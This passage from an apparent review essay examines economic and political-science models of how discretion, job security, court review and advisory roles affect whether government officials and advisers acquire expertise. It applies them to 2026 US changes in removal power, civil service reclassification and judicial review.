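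Gailmard and Patty also exclude payments for learning from their model, for much the same reasons that Stephenson gives. A legislature that could observe training and reward it with money might turn slackers into experts. They point out that discretion, by contrast, would still work if the legislature could not see who had learned. Slackers leave for better pay, so the legislature can infer that anyone who stays is an expert.

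The legislature cannot punish an official for a bad outcome in the first period either, a possibility Gailmard and Patty leave to later work. Her chance of keeping the job is also the same whether or not she has learned, whereas supporters of easier dismissal want managers to remove poor performers. If experts were safer than other officials, the risk of dismissal could encourage learning. But the threat works only on people who want to keep their jobs, and the government wage in this model is low enough that uninformed officials already want to leave for better pay.

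Finally, at least part of the expertise has to be relationship-specific, meaning that it loses value when the official leaves. Other employers pay for a fully portable skill, so people have a reason to acquire it even without tenure or discretion. A lawyer at a competition regulator may study merger law because law firms will pay for it, even if she has no interest in the regulator's policies and expects to leave soon. Gailmard and Patty say that their results hold if even a small part of a skill's value is lost on leaving. But they also assume that expertise does not raise outside pay enough to make slackers learn. That assumption could fail for a mostly portable skill, and the government's problem would then be to keep its experts, not to get people to learn.

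### Evidence from federal executives

Mark Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, defines politicisation as concentrating influence over policy among political appointees. In the model's terms, career officials lose discretion but may keep their job security. He concludes that politicisation reduces an agency's expertise because more people leave and those who remain invest less in learning.

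In a later article in *The Journal of Politics*, Richardson used an original survey of US federal executives. He found that civil servants who disagreed with their agency's appointees were more likely to see the agency as politicised. Those who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise. In *Schedule F*, a review of research on civil service reform, Rachel Potter describes those activities as attending training seminars and consulting outside policy experts.

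This survey comes closer to testing the model than most studies of the civil service, because it measures learning as well as departures. But it relies on executives' own perceptions, and someone who is unhappy at work for another reason may both describe the agency as politicised and skip the seminars. The survey also cannot show whether discretion would be enough without tenure, since most career staff in the system it covers had both legal protection and some influence.

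These officials have had a long time to build up knowledge specific to government. Good Authority's *Trump could dramatically reshape the civil service if he wanted to* describes a survey of civil servants by Richardson and the political scientist David Lewis. Respondents from the Senior Executive Service, who rank just below the top political appointees, had worked in government for an average of 18 years and earned an average of $166,000.

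Studies of turnover support the part of the argument about staying in the job. Bertelli and Lewis found that federal executives with more agency-specific knowledge were less likely to intend to leave. Good outside options made executives more likely to intend to leave, unless they had invested heavily in such knowledge. Executives were also more inclined to leave when their agency's senior staff had little influence over policy. These findings fit the model, but they measure intentions rather than actual departures, and people who already plan to stay have more reason to acquire agency-specific knowledge.

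*The interactive effects of professionalism and politicization*, a study of US federal employees by Soni, Mistur and Emidy, linked professionalism to greater engagement at work and a lower intention to leave. The link was weaker in agencies with a larger share of political appointees.

*Career civil servants’ socially embedded responses to democratic backsliding* uses a survey, interviews and a focus group to study how Israeli officials reacted to the government's attempt to curb the Supreme Court and replace legal advisers with political appointees. Officials who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave and less likely to exert effort at work. The study attributes this partly to their expecting to have less influence in future. Officials can evidently respond to a loss of discretion before it happens, as the model requires, although effort at work includes more than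 learning.

Broader comparisons tend to favour merit systems, which hire and promote people on qualifications and performance and protect them from arbitrary dismissal. Potter reports a meta-analysis of 96 studies, covering more than 150 countries, that associates these practices with better government performance and less corruption. In another study, replacing patronage with merit selection in US post offices reduced delivery errors and staff turnover. But merit systems also change who gets hired, so these results don't isolate the effect of secure jobs, and better performance need not come from more learning.

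One study in Potter's review found that US agencies made fewer rules, and made them more slowly, when career staff and agency heads were further apart ideologically. The study attributes the delay to agencies gathering more information and considering feedback. If that is right, disagreement with a superior can increase research, at least on a particular rule. This resembles Stephenson's case in which an agency studies a chemical because evidence is its only way to avoid a decision it dislikes. The study's explanation is compatible with Richardson's finding if officials who expect a dispute gather evidence for the rule they are working on but spend less time on general training.

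### Losing experts and failing to train them

An agency can lack expertise because its experts have left or because its staff never acquired it. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, model the departure of experts. They use Gailmard and Patty's distinction between zealots and slackers and add a president whose own staff can also draft policy.

The official makes less effort to draft a policy when the president's staff are also drafting one, even if she and the president want the same policy. Suppose both want a policy 0.75 above the status quo. If only the official can draft it, she makes enough effort to succeed with probability 0.375. If the president's staff work on it too, she makes less effort because her draft will sometimes be unnecessary, and her probability of success falls to about 0.27. Aghion and Tirole found the same effect when a manager investigates projects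 herself.

Cameron and de Figueiredo then let the official quit after the president has chosen a policy. Quitting does not stop the policy, but it lets her avoid taking part in something she opposes, which they call keeping "clean hands". However, she gives up the chance to influence policy under a later president.

The officials who leave are often moderates. Suppose a hostile president imposes a policy that lowers the payoff of any official on the other side by 0.2 if she stays to carry it out. There is an even chance that the next president will be friendly and want a policy of 0.75. An official who also wants 0.75 can expect to gain about 0.14 from staying to work under the next president, so she leaves. An official who wants 1.5 or more can expect to gain about 0.25, so she stays. As power alternates between two ideologically extreme parties, the agency is increasingly left with extremists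 and slackers. Presidents still have an incentive to centralise, because they get the policies they want now and the damage falls on their successors.

Evidence on when civil servants leave partly fits this account. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite research, including *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis 2016), showing that more civil servants leave after the presidency changes party. The increase is greatest at the highest levels and among people whose views differ most from the new president's. That last finding fits poorly with the model's prediction that the most extreme opponents are the most likely to wait, but it is consistent with the prediction that officials on the president's own side will mostly stay.

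In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, effort goes into one proposal at a time, and nobody acquires knowledge that lasts from one period to the next. The damage comes from lower effort and from slackers replacing motivated people. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an agency can lose expertise even if nobody resigns or is dismissed. An official who thinks she may soon lose her post decides not to study the subject, and she may still not know it if she keeps the job for ten years.

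Personnel records show departures within months, but they can easily miss a failure to learn, so low turnover does not show that an insecure workforce is still investing in expertise. The two problems also have different remedies. A government that has lost its experts may be able to hire some of them back, but if its staff never acquired expertise, it has to give them an incentive to do so.

### Removal power in 2026

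Two changes in the United States have made it easier to remove officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the statutory limits on a president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another commissioner in March 2025, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the limits.

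Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion rests on accountability. He reasons that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible for how officials use that power only if he can dismiss them. If commissioners can defy him, voters may not know whom to blame. Roberts also denies that protecting an agency from the president produces government by technical experts. He argues that it often makes the agency more subservient to Congress.

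Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, doubts that neutral experts ever ran these commissions. He points out that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his post mainly to party loyalty. Gailmard and Patty are also sceptical of neutral expertise, but their model implies that a principal may do better with biased experts than with none.

In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor argues that Congress gave commissioners long fixed terms partly to let expertise develop, and that a president can now cut those terms short at will. She wants decisions on matters like nuclear energy and chemical hazards to depend on judgement and expertise as well as on who holds office. She also argues that protection from removal keeps presidents from using agencies to reward their allies and punish their enemies.

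The majority could be right about the Constitution even if the dissent is right about expertise. Gailmard and Patty's model could explain Sotomayor's claim, but applying it to commissioners is an inference. Commissioners who are less likely to serve a full term have less to gain from learning. But a president who can choose commissioners who share his aims may give them more discretion, which would encourage them to learn. Commissioners may also bring or acquire legal knowledge that is valuable in other jobs, and their incentive to acquire it depends less on job security.

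The majority left open the status of the Federal Reserve and some specialised courts, and did not decide whether career civil servants can keep their protection. Sotomayor warned that the majority's reasoning could also apply to those civil servants.

By then, the administration had already removed protection from some career officials through a new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career. Bogardus reported in early June 2026 that close to 8,000 positions would move into it (*Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to reclassify the staff, who would lose most civil service protections, according to Wagner (*Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The White House says the change will improve accountability (Hunt, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*).

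The policy revives Schedule F, which Trump ordered in October 2020 and President Biden revoked before it took full effect. Potter cites estimates that the original version could have covered as many as 50,000 employees. The 2026 group is much smaller, but about twice as large as the roughly 4,000 federal positions that were already open to political selection when she wrote.

Officials who work on policy and can now be dismissed at will resemble the zealot who has discretion but no job security. Applying the model to them is again an inference, but if it holds, the effect depends on how likely they think dismissal is. In the illustration, a zealot would still choose to learn if the chance of keeping the job fell from 95% to 60%, but not if it fell to 50%. A rule that managers rarely used might therefore have little effect on learning, but a few highly visible dismissals could have a large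 effect.

None of the studies described above covers the months since either change, so none measures the effect on staffing or training. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that the career Senior Executive Service shrank by 30% in the first year of Trump's second term. That decline came before both the ruling and the reclassification, and the figure does not measure whether those who stayed are learning less.

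Georgia, Florida and Texas moved employees to at-will employment more than two decades ago, but those reforms provide limited guidance. Potter notes that researchers mostly surveyed staff only once, after the change. Measuring the effect of Schedule Policy/Career on learning would require training records from before June 2026, preferably for both the reclassified officials and similar colleagues who kept their protection.

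## Courts and reviewers that can block an agency's rules

A US court reviewing a federal agency's rule can usually only block it, either by striking it down or by making it so hard to defend that the agency may not pursue it. The court cannot dismiss the officials who wrote the rule, a power that *Trump v. Slaughter* extended for the president. The risk of wasted work discourages research, but the burden of defending a rule can also encourage it by giving officials a reason to find out whether the rule is worth the effort.

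### Hard look review and White House review

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its choice. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. It usually makes changing a rule more work than leaving it alone. It applies to repeals as well as new requirements, and in *State Farm* the agency had repealed a requirement it had adopted earlier.

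Courts still use hard look review in 2026. *Federal Administrative Law* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) describes *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, a 2025 case about flavoured e-cigarettes in which the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for agencies accused of switching policy without good reason. A court first asks whether the agency changed its position and, if it did, whether it explained the change adequately. An agency that wants to reverse a policy must therefore explain more than one that keeps its old policy.

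The White House reviews agencies' rules through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Executive orders issued by Presidents Reagan and Clinton require agencies to send OIRA their major proposals. OIRA has no formal veto, but it can return a proposal for further consideration and in practice delay it indefinitely. OIRA puts particular weight on cost-benefit analysis.

Lawyers have long disagreed about how hard look review affects agencies' expertise. Its defenders say agencies must know their subject for their rules to survive in court. Hammond (2024) argues that this kind of review makes the best use of the respective strengths of courts and agencies. Critics reply that it moves money from scientists to lawyers, who build a record after the agency has actually made its decision. Stephenson initially sets both claims aside and asks what would happen if review only made rules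 harder to adopt.

### When a burden leads to more research

In Stephenson's 2007 model, an agency must decide whether to adopt a rule, such as a ban on asbestos. The rule's benefit to the agency, *b*, may turn out to be negative. Adopting the rule has an "enactment cost", *k*, which stands for the paperwork, delay and litigation that the overseer imposes on the agency. There is no cost to doing nothing. The agency knows *k* when it chooses *p*, its chance of learning *b*. If it learns *b*, it adopts the rule when *b* is greater than *k*. If it learns nothing, it adopts the rule when the average benefit, μ, is greater than *k*.

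Research is valuable only if it might change the agency's decision. When μ is above *k*, an uninformed agency would regulate, so research helps if it reveals that *b* is below *k*, and the agency avoids a loss of *k − b*. When μ is below *k*, it would do nothing without research, so research helps if it reveals that *b* is above *k*, and the agency gains *b − k*.

For example, suppose *b* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3, so μ is 1, and research costs *p*²/2. The agency then sets *p* equal to the value of information, which is (*k* + 1)²/8 when *k* is between −1 and 1 and (3 − *k*)²/8 when *k* is between 1 and 3.

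| Enactment cost, *k* | What an uninformed agency would do | Findings that would change its mind | Value of information, and so *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regulate | *b* below 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | Regulate | *b* below 0.5 | 0.281 |
| 1 | Either | *b* on the other side of 1 from its guess | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | Nothing | *b* above 1.5 | 0.281 |
| 2 | Nothing | *b* above 2 | 0.125 |

With no enactment cost, the agency is fairly sure that it should regulate. Regulating would be wrong only one time in four, and by 0.5 on average, so information is worth 0.125. At a cost of 1, the average benefit equals the cost, so the agency has no reason to prefer either choice. Each has an even chance of being wrong, by 1 on average. At a cost of 2, the agency is fairly sure that it should not regulate, and research helps only in the one case in four where the benefit is above 2.

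So raising the burden from 0 to 1 makes the agency four times as likely to learn the facts, and raising it from 1 to 2 brings that likelihood back to where it started. The court doesn't need to be able to tell an informed agency from an uninformed one to have these effects. A court that understands nothing about asbestos can still get an agency that was keen to ban it to do more research, by making the ban burdensome to adopt.

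Stephenson applies the same reasoning to police officers who need a search warrant. If the application is burdensome, officers who would otherwise search a house on a hunch will investigate more, because a pointless search now takes more work. Officers who would otherwise search only with good evidence will investigate less, because even a promising lead may not justify the work of applying.

The model also applies when the agency has several options and the overseer can make some harder to adopt than others. Research becomes more attractive to the agency if the overseer makes it harder to adopt the option the agency would choose without research, and less attractive if the overseer makes any other option harder to adopt. Suppose an uninformed agency would put warning labels on asbestos products. Tougher review of labels would lead it to study asbestos more, but tougher review of a complete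 ban would lead it to study asbestos less, because it would have less use for evidence that a ban was needed.

Both defenders and critics of hard look review may therefore be overlooking some of its effects on research. Even if the defenders are right that research makes a rule easier to defend in court, review might reduce research by an agency that would otherwise do nothing, because the remaining burden makes regulation less attractive. And review might increase research by an agency determined to regulate, even if the critics are right that it diverts money to lawyers. In either case, we cannot tell from Stephenson's model which effect is larger.

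An overseer should set the burden differently when it affects the agency's expertise. If expertise were fixed, an overseer would set the burden to correct for any disagreement with the agency, and one that agreed with the agency would impose none. In the illustration, an overseer that agrees with the agency completely does best at *k* = 0.5, assuming that the research costs the overseer nothing. It loses some mildly useful rules, but the agency learns the facts more than twice as often. An overseer that wants the rule only if *b* is above 2 does best to set *k* at 1.5, accepting some rules it dislikes so that the agency learns the facts more often.

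These gains can be very small compared with the burden. When the agreeing overseer raises *k* from 0 to 0.5, its payoff rises by about 0.01 and the agency's falls by about 0.47. Stephenson's overseer ignores that loss because enactment costs do not affect it directly. If the burden is taxpayer-funded work or delays a useful rule, the public may be worse off even though the agency knows more.

The overseer in the model also announces the burden in advance and applies it regardless of what the agency learns. Real judges may be less consistent. Stephenson cites evidence, which he calls "hardly conclusive", that they scrutinize decisions more closely when they disagree with them. He also cites a study of hydroelectric licensing in which procedures designed to make a particular decision more burdensome influenced agencies more than general procedures did. The study supports the idea that burdens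 change decisions, but it does not measure how much research the agencies did.

### Work that a court can see

Judges can check whether an agency held hearings, compiled a detailed record and answered objections. They are less able to judge the agency's science, and they never see much of the informal analysis behind a rule. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007), this difference in what judges can assess determines what kind of work the agency does.

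In the model, an agency can improve a rule for everyone through two kinds of effort, only one of which the overseer can observe. Both are burdensome to the agency. The overseer cannot judge the rule's quality directly, so it infers the unobservable effort from the observable effort and upholds the rule if it expects the rule to be better than the status quo.

Because visible and hidden work draw on the same staff and time, an agency that has to do more visible work does less hidden work. Suppose, for example, that a rule's quality is twice the square root of the visible work plus twice the square root of the hidden work, and that the agency's disutility from effort is half the square of the total. The court values the status quo at 3.5, so it upholds a rule only if it expects the rule's quality to be at least 3.5.

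| | Visible work | Hidden work | Quality | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.17 | 2.38 |
| Court sees only the visible work | 1.34 | 0.35 | 3.50 | 2.07 |
| Court sees all the work | 0.77 | 0.77 | 3.50 | 2.33 |

Review improves the rule because the agency works harder overall. Compared with what it did without review, the agency does more than twice as much visible work but only a little over half as much hidden work. It could produce an equally good rule with about 10% less effort by dividing its time evenly, which both sides would prefer. It doesn't because the court would then see only 0.77 of visible work and infer that the rule was not good enough.

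Court review can deter an agency from issuing useful rules. If the agency values the status quo at 2.2, it would regulate with no review or with a court that saw all of its work, but not with a court that saw only half of it. The prospect of review may then prevent a rule that would have left both the agency and the court better off, even though no case ever reaches the court.

The model treats effort as anything that improves a rule, including research, consultation and hard work. Whether review increases expertise therefore depends on whether judges can see the work that produces knowledge. Review may well lead an agency to learn more if judges can see the studies it commissions, but expertise could fall, even as the rule improves, if they see mainly the legal record and the learning happens in conversations between scientists. This goes beyond what Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show,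 but it follows from how the agency in their model divides its time. An inspector who reads an audit firm's files may have a similar effect on its auditors.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court's justices disagreed about this kind of evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a single air pollution plan for 23 states. Commenters objected that its cost assessment assumed all of the states would take part, and the agency replied mainly by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. As Hickman and colleagues describe the case, five justices found that the agency had given no reasoned response. The four dissenters pointed to signs in the rule and its supporting documents that the emissions limits rested on nationwide industry data and did not depend on how many states took part. If they were right, the agency's analysis was sound and its mistake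 was explaining it too briefly. The ruling would then give agencies a reason to answer every comment at length, but not necessarily to acquire more expertise.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that courts need not force agencies to reveal more of what they do, because the agency in their model already wants to be open. In the table, the agency gains 0.26 if the court can see all its work, since it no longer has to prove itself by inefficient means. The work stays hidden because the overseer cannot understand it, or because the burden of showing it would outweigh the benefit. They therefore recommend hiring more knowledgeable overseers or making disclosure easier. OIRA, for example, had hired more staff with scientific training by the time they wrote.

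*Lessons from OIRA Review for Congress's Use of Agency Expertise* (2024) offers some support for the view that agencies share information willingly, noting that agency experts routinely share what they know and that federal rulemaking depends on it. But the model's result requires an overseer that cannot credibly reject a rule that is better than the status quo. An overseer that could credibly reject such a rule could use what it learned to demand even harder work, and the agency might then prefer to withhold information. The model also assumes that the two sides share basic aims, such as cleaner air at a reasonable cost, even if they weigh them differently. An agency pursuing something the court objects to would have more reason to withhold what it knows.

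Whether review is good for the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. Suppose first that the agency wants what the public wants but is lazy, and that the effort it avoids would be no burden to the public. The public then benefits from an overseer more hostile to regulation than the public is, up to the point where the agency gives up. If the status quo is worth 2.2 to the agency, it would meet a court's demand for a quality of about 3.43 but would produce no rule if the court demanded 3.5.

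Now suppose that the agency works hard enough but is biased towards regulation, that the court shares the public's view, and that the agency's time has other good uses. A rule that just satisfies the court is then no better for the public than the status quo, and the public also loses the other uses of the agency's time. In the illustration, the public gets 3.5 from the status quo and only 2.07 from the rule after subtracting that loss. Review helps only by deterring the agency from regulating at all. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that the public could do at least as well in this case by either leaving the agency alone or banning regulation.

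### Reviewing procedure or judging substance

Even an agency that has already done its research may not act on it. In *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, Turner (2022) models an agency that knows the facts from the start. It chooses how strict a policy to set and how much effort to put into carrying it out precisely. A procedural reviewer looks only at the effort, while a substantive reviewer also looks at the policy.

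Suppose an agency's ideal rule for a pollutant has a strictness of 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the pollutant's risk, with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The court always wants a rule 0.6 laxer than the agency does, and striking a rule down returns the strictness to 0. If the agency finds a high risk and sets 1.5, the court upholds the rule because its own ideal, 0.9, is closer to 1.5 than to 0. If the agency finds a middling risk and sets its ideal strictness of 1, the court strikes the rule down because it wants 0.4, which is closer to 0 than to 1.

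An agency that finds a middling risk therefore does best to exaggerate it and set the rule at 1.5. High risks are common enough that the court lets the rule stand, so the court gets 1.5 when it wanted 0.4. In this case the court would do better to review only procedure and not the rule's content, because the agency would then have no reason to disguise what it knew and would set the rule at 1.

The agency may also hide what it knows by being too lax. If a high risk called for a strictness of 3 rather than 1.5, an agency that found a middling risk would overshoot too far by exaggerating it, so it would set a strictness of 0 to please the court. The court prefers that to an honest rule of 1, so it can benefit from reviewing substance. In the online appendix to Turner's article, procedural review is better for the court in cases like this only if it leads the agency to implement the policy carefully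 when it otherwise would not, and the court values the added precision more than its influence over the policy.

Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, study an expert who makes a recommendation that an overseer with different goals can accept or reject. Under some conditions, review leads the expert to make perverse choices and makes it less accountable to the overseer's wishes, so the overseer may prefer to give up review entirely. How likely this is depends on how far the two disagree, how important the decision is and how uncertain the right choice is.

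These two results concern how agencies use expertise they already have, whereas Stephenson's 2007 model concerns whether they acquire it. But substantive review may also discourage some research. An agency that expects to set 1.5 whether the risk is middling or high has no reason to pay for a study to find out which it is. This is an inference, because the models behind the two results don't include the decision to do research.

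Turner also shows how an overseer that disagrees with the agency can make it invest more. Turner's earlier article *Working smart and hard?* treats effort as an investment in implementing a policy accurately, and finds that review matters when the court's deference depends on that effort. The 2022 model can show how much disagreement is useful.

In the pollution example, suppose each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wants. Careful implementation reduces the variance of random errors from 0.2 to 0.1, and a defeat in court adds 0.2 to the agency's loss. Under procedural review, the court always upholds the agency's rules if it wants them no more than about 0.70 laxer than the agency does. The agency then takes care only if the effort adds no more than 0.1 to its loss. If the disagreement is between about 0.70 and 0.80, the court upholds only carefully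 implemented rules, and the agency will accept up to about 1.08 in added loss from effort to avoid defeat. Beyond 0.80, the court strikes down every rule and the agency makes no effort.

A friendly court therefore wastes its influence, and a very hostile one removes the agency's motive for effort. The agency makes the most effort when it can only just persuade the court. The range is narrow in this example, and the effort improves implementation rather than knowledge of the pollutant. The same reasoning could apply to research if the court could see how much the agency had done, but Turner does not model that.

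Visible effort by an agency can help a court even if the agency learns nothing from it. In an earlier article, *A Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, Stephenson argues that a court can benefit from demanding explanations it cannot understand. An agency will do the work of explaining only for a policy it values highly, so its effort signals what it already believes about the policy. If the court and the agency tend to benefit from the same policies, that signal gives the court a reason to think the policy is good.

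### *Loper Bright* and questions of law

The biggest recent change in judicial review came in 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The National Marine Fisheries Service had required some Atlantic herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for onboard observers, and the owners argued that Congress hadn't given it that power. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was permissible. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to the agency's view.

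*Stability Within the Judicial Review Pendulum* (Cass 2026) distinguishes between interpreting a statute and implementing it. *Loper Bright* concerns interpretation. Courts still use hard look review to decide whether an agency had good reasons for what it did within its powers. Interpretation and implementation are not always easy to separate, and people who challenge or defend a rule have an incentive to describe the dispute in whichever way helps them.

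None of the models above includes a court that decides questions of law in this way, so applying them to *Loper Bright* is an inference. A legal defeat differs from an enactment cost because research on the rule's effects may do nothing to prevent it. If the fisheries service lacks the power to charge boat owners, knowing more about herring won't make its rule lawful. Suppose that in the first illustration there is no enactment cost, but judges have an even chance of finding that the agency lacks the power to make the rule, whatever its benefits. The value of information then halves, from 0.125 to about 0.063, because half the time the agency could not use what it learned.

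That would reduce research mainly where the agency's powers are in doubt. Once a court has settled what the statute allows, the agency can study the remaining options with more confidence that its work will be useful. *Chevron* was less stable in one respect, because an agency could adopt a new permissible reading even after an appeals court had chosen a different one. Hickman and colleagues think this power was a major reason several justices turned against the doctrine. If readings now last longer, knowledge of how to regulate under them may stay useful longer.

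The size of these effects depends on whether the legal standard changes who wins in court. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of court decisions from 1875 to the end of the *Chevron* period, cautions that the link between deference rules and agencies' success in court is unclear and that the rules may not matter. If agencies can expect to win about as often as before, *Loper Bright* gives them little reason to change how much research they do.

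## Advisers who do not decide and are judged on their advice

An agency under judicial review writes the rule itself, but many experts, including many AI auditors and safety staff, only make recommendations that someone else is free to ignore. Such advisers can have more reason to look for evidence than experts who have the last word, because evidence is often their only means of influence. Based on Aghion and Tirole's model, we might instead expect them to learn less. Advisers may also worry about how their advice makes them look, and then they may ignore what they find or not look at all.

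### Learning in order to persuade

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, ask whether a principal should consult someone who disagrees with her. In their model, she must choose a number, such as a safety limit, and both she and the adviser want it to match a correct value that neither knows. They start with different guesses, and each knows the other's guess. The adviser chooses how much effort to make, and more effort gives him a higher probability of obtaining a piece of evidence. He can hide the evidence but cannot falsify it. The principal then chooses the number.

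Suppose the principal guesses 0 and the adviser guesses 1. Each thinks the error in their own guess has a variance of 1. The evidence is equally noisy, so each would move halfway from their guess towards the value it indicates. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit and the correct value.

Without evidence, the principal sets the limit at 0. The adviser then expects a loss of 2, 1 because nobody knows the correct value and 1 because he thinks her guess is wrong. If both of them see the evidence, his expected loss falls to 0.75, with 0.5 from the remaining uncertainty and 0.25 from their remaining disagreement of half a unit. Evidence is therefore worth 1.25 to him. An adviser who agreed with her guess would gain only from the lower uncertainty, so evidence would be worth 0.5 to him. The table gives the value of evidence for other advisers, assuming that nobody can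 hide it.

| Adviser | Principal decides | Adviser decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the principal's guess and aims | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guesses 1 higher | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Guesses 2 higher | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Shares her guess, but wants the limit 1 above the correct value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guesses 1 higher and wants the limit 0.5 above the correct value | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Guesses 1 higher and wants the limit 0.5 below the correct value | 0.75 | 0.50 |

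Che and Kartik call the extra value in the second and third rows a persuasion motive. The adviser thinks he is right, so he expects evidence to bring the principal closer to his view. An adviser who merely wants a higher limit whatever the facts expects the evidence, on average, to leave the limit where it was, so his bias hurts him as much with evidence as without it. A difference of opinion can therefore encourage learning even when a difference in aims alone does not.

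The adviser in the last row looks particularly useful because he works harder than an adviser who agrees with the principal about everything, yet has no reason to hide anything from her. Once they have both seen the evidence, his higher guess and his preference for a lower limit cancel out, so he wants exactly the limit she would choose.

Other advisers do hide evidence if they can. An adviser who thinks the correct value is high will hide a moderately low result but report a very low one, because a very low result changes his own mind too. The principal knows this, so if the adviser says he has found nothing, she suspects him of hiding a low result and sets the limit below her original guess. Che and Kartik call this rational response "prejudice". It gives the adviser a second reason to look for evidence, since he can avoid her suspicion only by showing her some.

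Disagreement thus makes an adviser learn more but disclose less. If effort were fixed, the principal would do best with an adviser who agreed with her. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses how much effort to make, she does better with one who disagrees at least slightly, because when the disagreement is small, the benefit of the extra effort outweighs the harm from hidden evidence. A small difference in aims does not always help her. In one of their numerical examples, a slightly biased adviser is worse for the principal than an unbiased one, and only a strongly biased adviser is better.

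The last column of the table shows why delegation can make an adviser complacent. If he makes the decision and finds no evidence, he sets the limit at his own guess and is fairly content with it. He no longer has to convince anyone, so evidence is worth only 0.5 to him however much he disagrees with the principal. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, nobody acts without information, so delegation does not make an uninformed adviser any more content. Which model fits a real adviser depends largely on what would happen if he had nothing to report. In a version of Che and Kartik's model where both sides do research and share their findings, the principal is always better off keeping authority over an adviser whose opinion differs from hers.

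Political scientists usually expect a principal to choose the expert whose aims are closest to her own, which they call the ally principle. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) argue that work on delegation has relied too heavily on standard assumptions, and they say that a theory should cover the cost of specialising. When specialising takes effort, the ally principle can fail even if the principal and the experts agree about the facts. Suppose the principal lets an expert set the limit only if he has learned the correct value, and otherwise sets it herself. Learning is worth 1 to an ally, who benefits only because it removes uncertainty. It is worth 1.25 to an expert who wants the limit 0.5 higher, because he also gets to set the limit where he wants it. If learning costs 1.1, only the second expert will do it, and the principal's expected loss is 0.25 with him,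 compared with 1 with the ally.

Disagreement helps only up to a point. Che and Kartik consider a principal who tends to dismiss evidence that conflicts with what she already believes. An adviser with extreme views then expects her to ignore much of what he finds, so he works less. He may also work less if she takes surprising evidence as a sign that he is incompetent.

Their empirical evidence is limited. They report a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent, and they interpret the extra length as an effort to persuade. But hard cases might produce both longer opinions and more dissents, and a longer opinion does not necessarily reflect more learning.

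### An adviser who must show proof

The persuasion motive is easier to see when there are only two choices. In another example, a company is about to release a product that is dangerous with probability 0.3. The adviser gains 1 if he stops a dangerous release and loses 0.2 if he stops a safe one. His research has a probability *p* of revealing whether the product is dangerous, and doing it reduces his payoff by *p*²/2.

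If he could block the release himself, he would do so even without evidence, because his expected payoff would be 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16. With evidence, he would block only dangerous products, and his expected payoff would be 0.30. Evidence would therefore be worth 0.14 to him, so he would set *p* at 0.14.

Now suppose the adviser can only advise, and the principal releases the product unless he shows her proof that it is dangerous. He gets nothing without evidence, so learning is worth the full 0.30 to him and he searches about twice as hard.

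| | Adviser can block | Adviser must show proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he learns the truth | 14% | 30% |
| Chance that a dangerous product goes on sale | 0% | 21% |
| Chance that he stops a safe product | 60% | 0% |

More research does not make the public safer here. The adviser with a veto knows less but stops every dangerous product, along with most of the safe ones. Whether the principal should give him a veto depends on how much she loses when a safe product is stopped. If she loses 0.6 each time, she expects to gain 0.09 when he must show proof and to lose about 0.06 when he has a veto. If she loses only 0.2, as he does, she expects to gain 0.18 with the veto and 0.09 without it.

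Requiring proof increases this adviser's research only because he would block the product if he knew nothing. If he too lost 0.6 from stopping a safe product, he would not block it without evidence, and learning would be worth 0.30 to him under either arrangement. The effect of the burdens that courts impose on agencies likewise depends on what the agency would do uninformed.

The burden of proof also matters. If the principal stopped every product unless someone proved it safe, the original adviser would get 0.16 without doing anything, and learning would again be worth only 0.14. Stephenson (2008) examines rules of this kind for courts in *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law*. A court can encourage research by forbidding an agency to act without supporting evidence, or by letting it act even if it finds evidence against its own proposal. Either rule may lead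 to worse decisions once the research is done, so the court must weigh that loss against the extra research. It could instead require the agency to do research before acting, whatever the results.

In a model of juries by Gerardi and Yariv, which Che and Kartik describe, the principal can benefit from appointing a juror whose bias is opposite to hers. He dislikes the verdict she would reach without evidence, so new evidence can only help him or leave that verdict in place. When there are many possible decisions, he has less reason to expect evidence to help him, because it can also move the principal further from what he wants.

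### More information or different information

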